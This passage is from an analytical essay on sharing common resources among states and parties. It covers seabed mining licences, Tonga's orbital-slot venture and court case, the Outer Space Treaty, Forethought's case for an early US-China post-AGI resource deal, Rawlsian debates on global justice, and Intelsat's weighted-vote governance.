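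That first application covered about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. A combined application for exploration and mining, filed in early 2026, covers about 65,000. NOAA gave the paperwork initial approval in March, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). It later found the application fully compliant, and the company then expected the whole process to end before April 2027, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In late May NOAA certified a separate exploration application for another 122,000 square kilometres, which the company estimates hold 1.02 billion tons of ore, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). Although the headline describes an approved license, the certification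 only cleared the way for an environmental review. A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said in June that its exploration application had passed the initial check, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

Conservation groups sued on 30 September. One of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses NOAA in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) of withholding studies that the public needed to comment on an application. On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The United States, which is outside the Convention, may thus become the first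 state to authorise commercial mining in the common heritage.

The formula helps explain why the United States might prefer this. It has 4.2% of the world's people and about 6.2 times the world's average income, so its claim would be only about a fiftieth of Nigeria's if η were 1. Licensing its own companies also raises its disagreement point in any later talks, by an amount that depends on whether other countries treat the metal as lawfully mined and let their firms buy it. Nauru and Tonga have no similar alternative, and they risk losing the business of a company that has found a stronger state to sponsor it.

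### Two ways to hand out orbital positions

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio frequencies, uses two systems for the geostationary orbit. In the frequency bands that most commercial satellites use, the first to file has priority. A government notifies the ITU of the position and frequencies it wants, and later filers have to avoid interfering with its use of them. A filing now lapses if no satellite uses it within seven years. In other bands, a plan adopted in 1988 gives every member state at least one position, with 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction, for service to its own territory. A state keeps this allotment even if it never launches a satellite. Developing countries had pressed for such a plan because they feared that the orbit would be full before they could afford satellites.

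These allotments are equal in spectrum but very unequal in value. India's could serve 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu's about 9,500. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) reports that a satellite could cost upwards of $100 million in the 1980s. At that price, Tuvalu would have had to spend more than $10,000 per inhabitant to use its position.

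A first-come position, by contrast, can serve any region the satellite can see, so a small state can file for one that covers a rich market and let a company use it. Private operators couldn't claim positions themselves, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that they were looking among small and poor countries for a government that would claim them in return for a share of the profit. Tonga is the best-known case, and Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) lists Gibraltar, Papua New Guinea and Bermuda among the others that filed for companies.

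### Tongasat

The idea came from Mats Nilson, an American who had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation. In 1985 the American regulator had withdrawn a licence from his own satellite company because it lacked capital. The international rules had no such test, and almost any sovereign state could reserve an unused position free of charge. Nilson began lobbying the king of Tonga in 1987, and in April 1988 the acting prime minister agreed in writing that a new company, Friendly Islands Satellite Communications (usually called Tongasat), would be the kingdom's exclusive agent.

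On 23 March 1990 Tonga registered claims to sixteen orbital positions over Asia and the Pacific, which Van Fossen puts at almost 9% of the 180 that the spacing rules allowed. Nilson expected each to rent for about $2 million a year. Five Intelsat members protested that Tonga was hoarding positions to lease them at a speculative profit. In June 1991 Tonga gave up all but six, and it soon added three more. With nine positions, it was the sixth-largest claimant, after the United States, Britain, the former Soviet Union, China and Japan.

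Tonga's claims brought in business, partly because its prices were low. Leasing a transponder, the unit that relays signals, cost as little as $700,000 a year on a satellite in a Tongan position, while Australia's Optus charged more than $4 million. But Tonga had to defend its positions. In 1992 an Indonesian company's satellite moved into one of them, and Tonga threatened to jam Indonesian communications. In 1996 Tonga complained that Indonesia was jamming the position, and the dispute ended when both countries adjusted their satellites to share it. In 1994 China launched a satellite close to another Tongan position. After protests from Tonga and Japan, the satellite moved to a position that Tonga leased out.

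The king had not wanted a direct part in the company and suggested his daughter, Princess Salote Pilolevu Tuita, as a shareholder. Her stake began at 40%, rose to 60% after another shareholder died, and later reached 80%, with an arrangement for her to acquire Nilson's remaining 20%. She said her investment would spare the government risk and earn profits to give to the Red Cross, a hospital and a water system. Her brother, who had sat on Tongasat's board, became foreign minister in October 1998. Within weeks Tonga switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing. Van Fossen considers China's promise to help Tonga earn income from its orbital positions a major factor in that decision.

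The largest payment followed another intrusion. In 2006 Tongasat discovered that a Chinese state agency had put a satellite at 130° East, where Tonga had priority. The Supreme Court of Tonga's judgment in *Public Service Association Incorporation v Kingdom of Tonga* (2018) records that Tongasat spent years negotiating, at its own expense, over a proposed price of $75 million, and that Tonga eventually gave up its priority for $49.9 million, which China insisted on calling grant aid.

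The first payment, $24.45 million, arrived in September 2008. The prime minister, Lord Sevele, had agreed with the princess to split it equally. He considered Tongasat's agency contract unfair because the company paid all the costs. But the government also used $8.76 million of its own half to clear Tongasat's debts to the state, which left it with about $3.46 million. The second payment, $25.45 million, arrived in June 2011 under a new government, formed after the first election in which commoners chose most of parliament. Tongasat received $18.66 million directly, and the other $6.79 million paid its taxes. In all, Tongasat benefited from 93% of the money.

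A public servants' union and the opposition politician 'Akilisi Pohiva sued. In August 2018 Lord Chief Justice Paulsen ruled that both payments were public money and that the government had spent them unlawfully, because parliament had never voted for the expenditure. A contract with Tongasat could not replace that vote. He added that the breaches were not merely technical.

But the judge dismissed the claims for repayment because only the kingdom could bring them. It had not done so, though Pohiva was by then prime minister, and nobody explained why. The judge noted that there could be sensible reasons not to pursue the money, including what Tongasat had spent and the shared expectation that it would receive something. The company appealed. In 2019 a judge ordered it to pay about $15,000 in security or have the appeal halted, according to RNZ's *Tonga's Supreme Court stays Tongasat appeal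 until costs paid* (2019). Pohiva alleged in court papers that the princess had stripped the company of its assets. Tongasat and its backers denied any wrongdoing.

Tonga's standing to file remains valuable. According to Space Intel Report, SpaceX filed in October 2023 for a network of 29,988 satellites with Tonga as its regulatory home.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, rather than seabed law or ITU filings, governs who may own a moon or a star, as far as any law does. Its first article makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", to be carried out for the benefit of all countries whatever their level of development. The second bans national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. An ITU filing therefore gives priority in using an orbital position but not ownership of it. In 1976 a group of equatorial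 countries claimed the stretches of orbit above them, but other states rejected the claim.

The treaty creates no body like the Seabed Authority to collect royalties and no formula for sharing them, so "the benefit of all countries" has little practical force when one country profits and another doesn't.

The parties to the Outer Space Treaty are states, partly because treaties are agreements between states and partly because of a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to allow only governments to operate in space, and the United States wanted room for private companies. They agreed that companies may operate, but a state has to authorise and supervise them and answers internationally for what they do. States are also liable for damage caused by the objects they launch.

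Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on "national" appropriation also covers what a company digs up. A 2015 American law gives citizens ownership of the space resources they extract but disclaims sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The United States takes much the same position on the seabed, where it claims no territory but licenses its companies to mine. If this approach were applied to galaxies, the ban on appropriation would remain in law, but whoever arrived first would end up with most of the matter.

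### What equal standing was worth

Equal claims have helped small states much less than their formal position suggests. They have still received no seabed royalties, and a national allotment in orbit is hard for a country like Tuvalu to use. Tonga did get something valuable, but through the first-come system, where it had equal standing to file and a founder who understood the rules before others did. That advantage is hard to repeat, because if every small state had filed for sixteen positions, they would have claimed the whole orbit many times over and the rules would have changed.

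Equal standing also depended on other states' willingness to respect it. China paid for 130° East in two instalments, about two and a half and five years after Tongasat found the Chinese satellite there. This suggests that a registered claim has some force even against a great power, but China paid about two thirds of the proposed price, and the claim had not kept its satellite out.

Tonga's experience more strongly supports the idea that whoever controls the state controls the share. Tonga had about 100,000 people, so the Chinese payments came to about $500 per person. The treasury kept about $35 per person, not counting money that settled Tongasat's debts and taxes. This is one case, in a small monarchy, and a country with stronger institutions might do better. But Tonga already had a law requiring parliament to approve the spending, and both an appointed government and an elected one ignored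 it. A treaty that gave each state an equal part of the long-term future would rely on every member's domestic institutions to do what Tonga's failed to do, with far more at stake.

There is still a good case for dividing resources among states. With few exceptions, it is clear which states exist, and a new one needs recognition from the others. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 since 1945, mostly through the end of empires and the break-up of federations, and no government has split its country to gain votes. States also have treasuries that can receive money and courts that can examine where it went, and they are responsible for what their companies do. The Tongan judge could rule on China's payment because the recipient was a state with a public finance law. If China had paid Tongasat directly, there would have been no public money to rule on.

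Recognition excludes people as well as inflated claims. Taiwan's 23 million people have no seat in either the Authority or the ITU. States are also more accountable to other states than to their own citizens. China knew whom to pay, and other governments know whom to blame if a satellite falls on their territory, but the Tongans who proved that the money had been misdirected couldn't demand it back.

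An AI delegate, a system that negotiates or votes on behalf of one person, could have read the contracts and accounts for every Tongan and raised the alarm sooner. It would not have recovered the money, because the plaintiffs already had the documents and still lacked the right to claim repayment. AI delegates would make a difference under a treaty among states only if the treaty gave each citizen a personal claim on the state's share that a court could enforce.

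## Two governments: proposals for a deal between the United States and China

Nearly every state can take part in dividing the seabed and satellite orbits, but proposals for sharing what advanced AI makes available often begin with only the United States and China. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the most detailed case for such a deal. It argues that both governments could gain by promising now to share future resources, while neither knows which of them would otherwise end up with nearly everything.

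### Insurance against losing the race

Forethought argues that two governments racing to build AI can both gain from a deal, but only before they know who will win, just as a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy only before lightning strikes the house. Suppose one government will achieve a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of all future resources, and each has a 50% chance of being the one. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser 1.

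The example assumes that both governments value every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Satisfaction is then the base-10 logarithm of resources, which is 4 for the winner, with 10,000 units, and 0 for the loser, with 1. With an even chance of winning, each government's satisfaction averages 2, the same as from a guaranteed 100 units. Each should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100, and a treaty could give each of them 5,000. Giving each government 100 units would leave both as well off as the race, so the treaty creates a surplus of 9,800 units.

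The surplus shrinks as the race becomes more lopsided. The table follows Forethought's model, and its last column applies Nash's formula with equal weights to the same numbers.

| Chance that the US would win | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Nash division (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | about 8,850 and 1,150 |
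| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | about 9,380 and 620 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | about 9,850 and 150 |

Suppose the governments wait a year, and one of them then has a 90% chance of winning, but nobody can tell today which. A treaty signed then would give the leader about 8,850 and the other about 1,150. A government that doesn't yet know which it will be would value this prospect the same as a guaranteed 3,200 or so, but it could have had 5,000 by signing at once. After one side has won, there is no surplus left and the winner has no reason to offer anything.

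Forethought proves a general version of this. If both sides have taken the available evidence into account, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move back would increase it, so on average waiting shrinks the surplus, even when one side is already ahead. The weaker side has more reason to hurry. The stronger side might prefer to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a better share for signing now, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

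Forethought adds two reasons why outsiders should want an early deal. The terms are likely to be more equal if the deal is made early, and the survival of both powers would give people two systems to compare and an alternative to move to. The two powers could also make moral trades with each other.

The same logic works for individuals. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources, and there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory will turn out to be true. If it is, resources do a hundred times as much good, which Ava cares about and Ben doesn't. He sells her all his units in the world where the theory is true, in return for 6 of hers in the world where it is false. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, but it can't rise much further, because Ben has nothing else she wants. In a large market of people like Ben, she could sell everything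 she holds in the world where the theory is false and raise her impact about ninefold. Two governments trading only with each other would face the same limit as Ava trading only with Ben, which is a disadvantage of having so few parties.

### What the argument takes for granted

In the example, the gain from a treaty comes mostly from the logarithm. A ruling party that wants its ideology to fill as much of the universe as possible might instead value every unit equally. To two governments like that, the race would be worth about the same as an equal treaty, so they would need some other reason to sign, such as the damage the race could do. If the race had a 10% chance of leaving nothing for either side, a deal would be worth about 1,000 units to them.

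Forethought also assumes that the loser falls back to almost nothing. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, doubts in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building artificial general intelligence would automatically bring dominance. The country that had it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. If the winner ended up with 7,000 units and the loser with 3,000, then with logarithmic tastes and even odds, each side would want at least 4,580 to sign, and the surplus from a deal would fall from 9,800 to about 830. A deal would still be worthwhile, but it would not justify large risks.

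Forethought's assumption that both sides agree on the odds matters less. If each government believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 units, and there would still be enough for both. Two equally confident governments could make a deal unless each put its own chances above about 92%. If one put its chances at 95% and the other at 90%, they would together want 10,291 units, which is too many for a deal.

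### Keeping the promise

In a comment on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a reader objected that stronger parties have often broken deals they made earlier. Forethought's longer paper on the same argument treats this as a serious problem, because once a government is confident that it could take everything, it has a strong reason to break the treaty, and neither sanctions nor a bad reputation would deter it.

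One remedy is for the two countries to grow in step, each punishing the other's small violations, so that neither reaches that point. This works only if each can see the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Forethought cites as precedents the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and inspections, but it worries that a country could build the decisive technology in secret.

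*AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, has a more concrete plan for this problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides audit. The forecasters estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the chips they missed. Fast economic growth would happen only in zones that all parties monitor. Without this arrangement, if the two economies started at the same size, an American economy growing by 150% a year would be nine times the size of a Chinese one growing by 100% a year after ten years.

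Alexander draws a less encouraging lesson from arms control than Forethought does. The START treaties lapsed after a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He concludes that the two countries should achieve whatever they want from their agreement within a decade or two. That may be long enough to make AI safe, but a division of galaxies would have to hold for far longer.

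Forethought therefore considers agreements that do not depend on goodwill. Each government could have an AI system enforce the treaty by damaging that government's own side if it cheated. The other government would have to verify that the system worked this way, which may be as hard as verifying the chips. The governments could also agree on terms for twenty years at a time, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years. But whichever government was stronger at renewal would set the new terms, so both might race to be the stronger one.

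### One system that answers to both

The two governments could instead jointly build the force that enforces their deal. Forethought imagines an impartial military controlled by AI systems that both countries helped to design, strong enough to deter either from cheating. It also cites a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that rival powers jointly develop frontier AI. The two countries would then bargain over how much influence each has on what the shared system does, rather than race to build their own.

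Giving each side "some influence" can produce quite different divisions of resources. Suppose the system maximises a weighted sum of the two governments' satisfaction, with a weight of 60% for the United States and 40% for China. If both have logarithmic tastes, the United States gets 60% of the resources. If both value each additional unit as much as the last, the United States gets everything, because each unit adds 0.6 to the sum when it goes to the United States and 0.4 when it goes to China. A government that accepted a 40% weight expecting a 40% share could end up with nothing. Designers could avoid this by fixing the shares directly or by maximising the product of the two governments' gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution.

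Joint development has an advantage when the two sides want different things. A single system could carry out trades like the one between Nils and Ruth, without either government having to check what the other was doing in a distant galaxy. But a design error would affect everyone. People would also lose the chance to compare two powers or move between them, which is much of what Forethought hoped to get from sharing.

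A world police force would be a tempting target for capture, but Forethought thinks AI enforcers could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would have designed them. It is "fairly unsure" that any mixture of these mechanisms would work, though more hopeful than not.

### The countries that only observe

The treaty in *AI 2040* includes other countries as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems generate. He says the arrangement isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, but it is a nice gesture in a utopian scenario.

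In Nash's formula, a party with nothing to fall back on still gets a share, because the others need its agreement. Washington and Beijing don't need the observers' agreement in this scenario, so the observers' share depends on the two governments' generosity. If the United States and China each took half of everything, the average American would get about 12 times an equal worldwide per-person share and the average Chinese citizen about 3 times, while the other 79% of humanity would get nothing. If the two governments set aside a tenth for everyone else, each of those people would get about an eighth of an equal share.

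The claim that no other country matters is also questionable. TSMC, which makes many of the world's most advanced AI chips, is in Taiwan. Alexander describes the places outside the United States and China where such companies operate as "client states kept on very short leashes". If he is wrong about Taiwan, its government could hold up the whole plan and should therefore be able to negotiate for more than observer status. *AI 2040* covers who gets which galaxies in a separate plan for space, which gives individuals a larger role than this treaty does.

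### What the two governments are actually discussing

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

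US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said they could also cover best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

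Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he again gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

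Neither government's published agenda includes sharing resources. The dialogue covers the "benefits" of AI, but only as a topic for exchanging views. The nearest thing to a distributive proposal came from Xi, outside the dialogue. In July he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Trump told the leaders of the Pacific economies that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

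The United States, meanwhile, is trying to stay ahead. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On Forethought's numbers, a government that gave itself a 90% chance of winning should still accept an equal split. But in practice, a government that confident is more likely to decide it doesn't need a deal, especially one it couldn't enforce. The dialogue may still help a later agreement, because reporting incidents and comparing tests would give officials some practice in checking each other's statements.

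### A share for whoever rules the state

Dividing the future between the American and Chinese governments would give half of it, or some other large share, to a one-party state. If the treaty were as durable as its designers hope, it might guarantee that state's rulers power over the people living in their share for as long as the resources lasted. By Toby Ord's estimate, half of the reachable universe would contain about 10²¹ stars. If each star supported only as many people as are alive today, 8 × 10³⁰ people could live under a government they had no means of removing.

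Dictatorships have so far ended because rulers die, soldiers refuse orders or foreign powers intervene. Medicine might stop rulers from dying, and automated armies might obey every order. The treaty itself would prevent foreign intervention, since an enforcer that kept the United States out of China's half would also keep out anyone who wanted to help the people living there. Perhaps a ruler with more galaxies than he could use would leave most of them empty. Many of the people in the rest might have good lives, but they would still depend on the continued goodwill of someone they hadn't chosen.

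A treaty could make each share conditional on universal rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, and have the common enforcer protect them. Forethought similarly proposes limits on how parties may use their resources. There appears to be plenty of room for such a condition, because at even odds of winning the race, a government with logarithmic utility should prefer any share above 100 units to racing. It could give up much of the value of a 5,000-unit share and still prefer the treaty. But China's rulers may care more about staying in control than about the number of galaxies, and they would resist free speech and elections more than a ban on torture. They would probably also demand conditions on the American share in return.

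The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a useful precedent. The Soviet Union obtained recognition of Europe's post-war borders and in exchange promised to respect human rights. Soviet dissidents formed a group to monitor compliance, and within seven years the arrest and exile of its members had closed it down. Still, the dissidents and their supporters abroad could cite the text. A treaty about space would need an enforcer that could act on complaints like theirs, and both governments would have to let it inspect their territory.

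Exit rights would require less supervision. Anyone could move from one government's share to the other's, and both governments would promise to admit those who came. Rulers would have more reason to treat people well if those who left took their part of the resources with them. If each government held half of all resources and a tenth of China's citizens left, a twentieth of the total would move with them. But people can't leave if they don't know that the alternative exists, and a government could create new people, digital or biological, who were content never to ask. The expansion of space will also eventually make travel between distant groups of galaxies impossible, so after some point people could no longer use the right to move between them.

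The remaining option is to refuse the deal. At even odds, refusal means a 50% chance that the one-party state gets everything, while an equal treaty gives it half for certain, so its expected share is the same. People who think a permanent dictatorship over half the universe is nearly as bad as one over all of it will prefer to gamble. The treaty is better for those who mainly want some part of the universe to stay free. The terms matter more when the odds favor the United States. If China had a 10% chance of winning, the Nash division would give it about 11.5%, but an equal split would give it 50%, five times its expected share from the race.

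Refusing a deal also carries risks that don't depend on China. A United States that controlled everything would have no rival, and if its own institutions failed, people would have nowhere else to go. The race could also end in an accident that left both countries with nothing. A treaty that covered only the next few decades, or only the solar system, would avoid locking in a ruler's share of the galaxies, but it would give up most of the insurance a broader deal would provide.

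Forethought's main worry about early deals in general is that the parties may make mistakes they can't undo. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for equal shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and didn't understand shares, so they sold the vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests tests of understanding, ways to cancel a deal that was plainly unwise when people made it, and caps on how much of their future resources people may commit, perhaps 10%. These safeguards suit individuals better than governments, because nobody is in a position to test whether a head of state understands what he is signing away on behalf of a billion people.

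### Peoples or persons

The objection to giving a share to an autocrat relies on a difference between a government and the people who live under it. John Rawls made that difference central to his theory of international justice in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He had earlier asked which principles individuals would choose for their own society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or beliefs. He now applied a similar device to representatives of whole peoples, who did not know the size of their territory or population, their strength, or their natural resources. He thought they would agree to respect one another as free and equal, keep treaties, honour human rights, and help societies too burdened by poverty or history to maintain decent institutions.

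Rawls used "a people" to mean a society whose members share institutions and what he called "common sympathies", and who are willing to offer others fair terms and keep them. He deliberately avoided the word "state". Traditional states pursue power and wealth, and may go to war for them and treat their own populations as they please. Rawls denied peoples the freedom to do either. On this view, a government is the agent of its people and can serve them badly.

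Rawls did not require every people to be liberal. A "decent" society may have an official religion and deny its members an equal vote if it respects basic human rights and consults them. But he excluded aggressive "outlaw states", and he did not consider a "benevolent absolutism" well ordered, because it respects human rights but gives its members no real part in political decisions. A treaty between whichever two governments are winning the AI race is therefore quite different from the agreement he had in mind. Forethought compares early deals to the veil of ignorance but concedes that the veil is only partial. Washington and Beijing don't know who will win, but they know how many people they govern and how strong they are.

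Charles Beitz had already argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that Rawls's method has implications beyond those Rawls drew. People who didn't know which resources their country had would agree to redistribute resources between countries, since nobody deserves to be born above an oil field. Unlike talents, which are at least part of the person who has them, resources are there for somebody to take. Beitz then argued that world trade makes humanity one scheme of cooperation, so Rawls's rule for a single society should apply worldwide, and inequalities would be just only if they benefited the worst-off people in the world.

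Thomas Pogge, in *Realizing Rawls* (1989), put every person in the world behind a single veil of ignorance. He argued that nationality is as much an accident of birth as race or class, so it shouldn't determine anyone's prospects. He also asked why representatives of peoples would care only about whether their institutions at home were just, and not about how well their members lived. In 1994 he proposed a tax on the natural resources that each country uses or sells, raising up to about 1% of world output for the global poor.

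Rawls replied that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and hardly at all on its resources. He cited Japan, which is rich with few resources, and Argentina, which has many resources but struggles. He also imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises while the other chooses a slower pastoral life. After some decades the first is twice as wealthy, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it to compensate the second for its own choice. He thought help for poor societies should aim to make them able to run just or decent institutions, and should stop once they can. He also objected that starting from persons would treat every non-liberal society as illegitimate, leaving decent peoples no room to live by their own conceptions of justice.

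The argument from political culture works least well for long-term resources. No country's culture or labour explains why a galaxy exists, and Beitz's claim that such things are there for somebody to take is strongest when nobody has touched them yet. The argument about choice is better, since one people might fill its galaxies while another left them wild. Cosmopolitans, who hold that persons are what ultimately matter, reply that a child born a thousand years later in the country that left its galaxies wild had no part in that choice. Rawls's target also gives a strange result. Almost any share of the reachable universe would be enough to support just institutions, so his principles would hardly limit how the rest was divided, even if one people got a million times as much as another.

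Rawls's point about toleration is harder to answer. A treaty that insisted on full liberal rights for everyone would be unacceptable to many societies, not only to their rulers, and his shorter list of human rights is closer to what both sides might sign. He also held that a decent society with an official religion must let dissenters leave and help them do so. He answered the complaint that this right is pointless unless another country admits them by saying that other rights, such as the right to marry, also depend on someone else's agreement. A treaty between two governments could address this problem by requiring each to admit people who left the other.

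Beitz and Pogge were mainly concerned with whose interests count, which does not settle who should negotiate. Under Pogge's resource tax, states would still pay the money and usually receive it, but where a government would steal it, the money would reach the poor through other channels. Two governments could likewise agree on shares that belonged to individuals.

The greatest danger in giving the shares to governments themselves may be that it would encourage coups. Pogge made this argument about natural resources in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). Whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil abroad, and the buyers become the legal owners, whereas someone who overpowers the guards of a warehouse can't pass on ownership of the goods inside. Pogge argued that this privilege makes a government worth capturing whatever its people think. An agreement that assigned half the reachable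 galaxies to each government would extend the same privilege to far more than oil, and would raise the reward for a coup in Washington as well as in Beijing.

If a treaty gave citizens personal claims, AI delegates could complain to the enforcer on their behalf. But the government of a one-party state would probably choose which delegates its citizens could use.

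## Companies and shareholders: Intelsat and Open Global Investment

A treaty between governments leaves out the companies that build advanced AI, and it makes citizens depend on what their rulers do with the national share. Companies could be the parties instead, with individuals, funds and governments buying shares in them. A person's part in the long-term future would then depend on how much they had invested, wherever they lived. States tried something close to this with satellites in the 1960s, when the United States had a large technological lead over its allies.

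### Votes by telephone traffic

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other countries. It began work as a privately owned company in February 1963, according to its anniversary history, COMSAT (1978). Telephone companies and the general public each held half the shares and had six representatives on the board, and the President appointed three more directors.

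Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US government didn't leave satellite communications to AT&T, which then carried nearly all American international calls. AT&T planned satellites in medium orbits that needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served the rich countries on either side of the Atlantic. The government wanted to reach developing countries before they turned to the Soviet Union, so it preferred geostationary satellites, which needed simpler stations. If AT&T had been the only party, the satellite network would probably have been different.

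In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, a consortium to own the satellite system. Members put up capital and paid for the satellite time they used. They received a profit on their investment, free access to the technology, and contracts in proportion to their stake if their prices and quality were competitive. The American government signed the treaty, but Comsat held the American share and managed the system.

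Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought puts the starting American share at 60.1%. Later members could together receive at most 17% of the votes, taken proportionally from every founder, which was supposed to keep the American share above 50.5%. But a 17% cut would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%. Histories of Intelsat usually give a starting share of 61%, which would fall to 50.6%.

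The United States could have outvoted all the other members combined under a simple majority rule, so on fourteen kinds of important decision it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, and the United States could then overcome European opposition with the support of those three countries. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously.

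Intelsat's votes were proportional to use, which gave nobody a reason to merge or split, as de Frutos's theorem would predict. The European countries nevertheless negotiated the founding terms as a single bloc to increase their bargaining power. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they would have fared badly without a deal whether or not they joined forces. The United States was happy to negotiate with a bloc because it was faster.

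The choice of negotiators mattered more. Within a month of the 1962 act, the American government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because it wanted weighted votes and expected them to demand one vote per state. By the time other countries joined, the founders had already settled whether votes would be weighted.

### A second chamber for states

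The Europeans accepted these terms because the 1964 agreement was temporary and promised new negotiations, and they expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Its text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) required approval by two thirds of the member states, which also had to hold two thirds of the investment quotas, so neither many small members nor a few large ones could bring it into force alone.

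The permanent agreement capped the United States' vote at 40%, however much it used the system, and ended Comsat's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. It also created an Assembly of Parties, in which each state had one vote, to deal with general policy and long-term objectives. A Board of Governors ran the system from day to day. Its seats went mainly to members with large enough investments, and some went to regional groups of smaller investors. States were parties to the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), and each government could sign the accompanying commercial contract itself or designate a telecommunications company to sign it.

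In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company. Fibre-optic cables and rival satellites had cut into its business, and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American motive for subsidising poor countries' calls. States no longer own the satellites, but they kept their equal votes in the Assembly, which survived in a small organisation called ITSO. According to ITSO (2025), the organisation still checks that the private operator maintains global coverage and doesn't discriminate between customers.

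### What Forethought would copy for AI

Forethought presents Intelsat as one model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), without claiming that such a project is a good idea. It thinks weighted votes, with larger majorities required for important decisions, could give the United States the control it would insist on while leaving its allies some real influence.

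How much influence each member would have depends on details that Forethought leaves open. Suppose the members were the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a possibility it mentions, and they voted in proportion to GDP. The United States would have about 79% of the votes, Britain 10%, Canada 6%, Australia 5% and New Zealand less than 1%. If important decisions again needed the United States plus another 12.5% of the votes, Britain would have a veto, because Canada, Australia and New Zealand together would have only about 11%. New Zealand's votes could never change a result.

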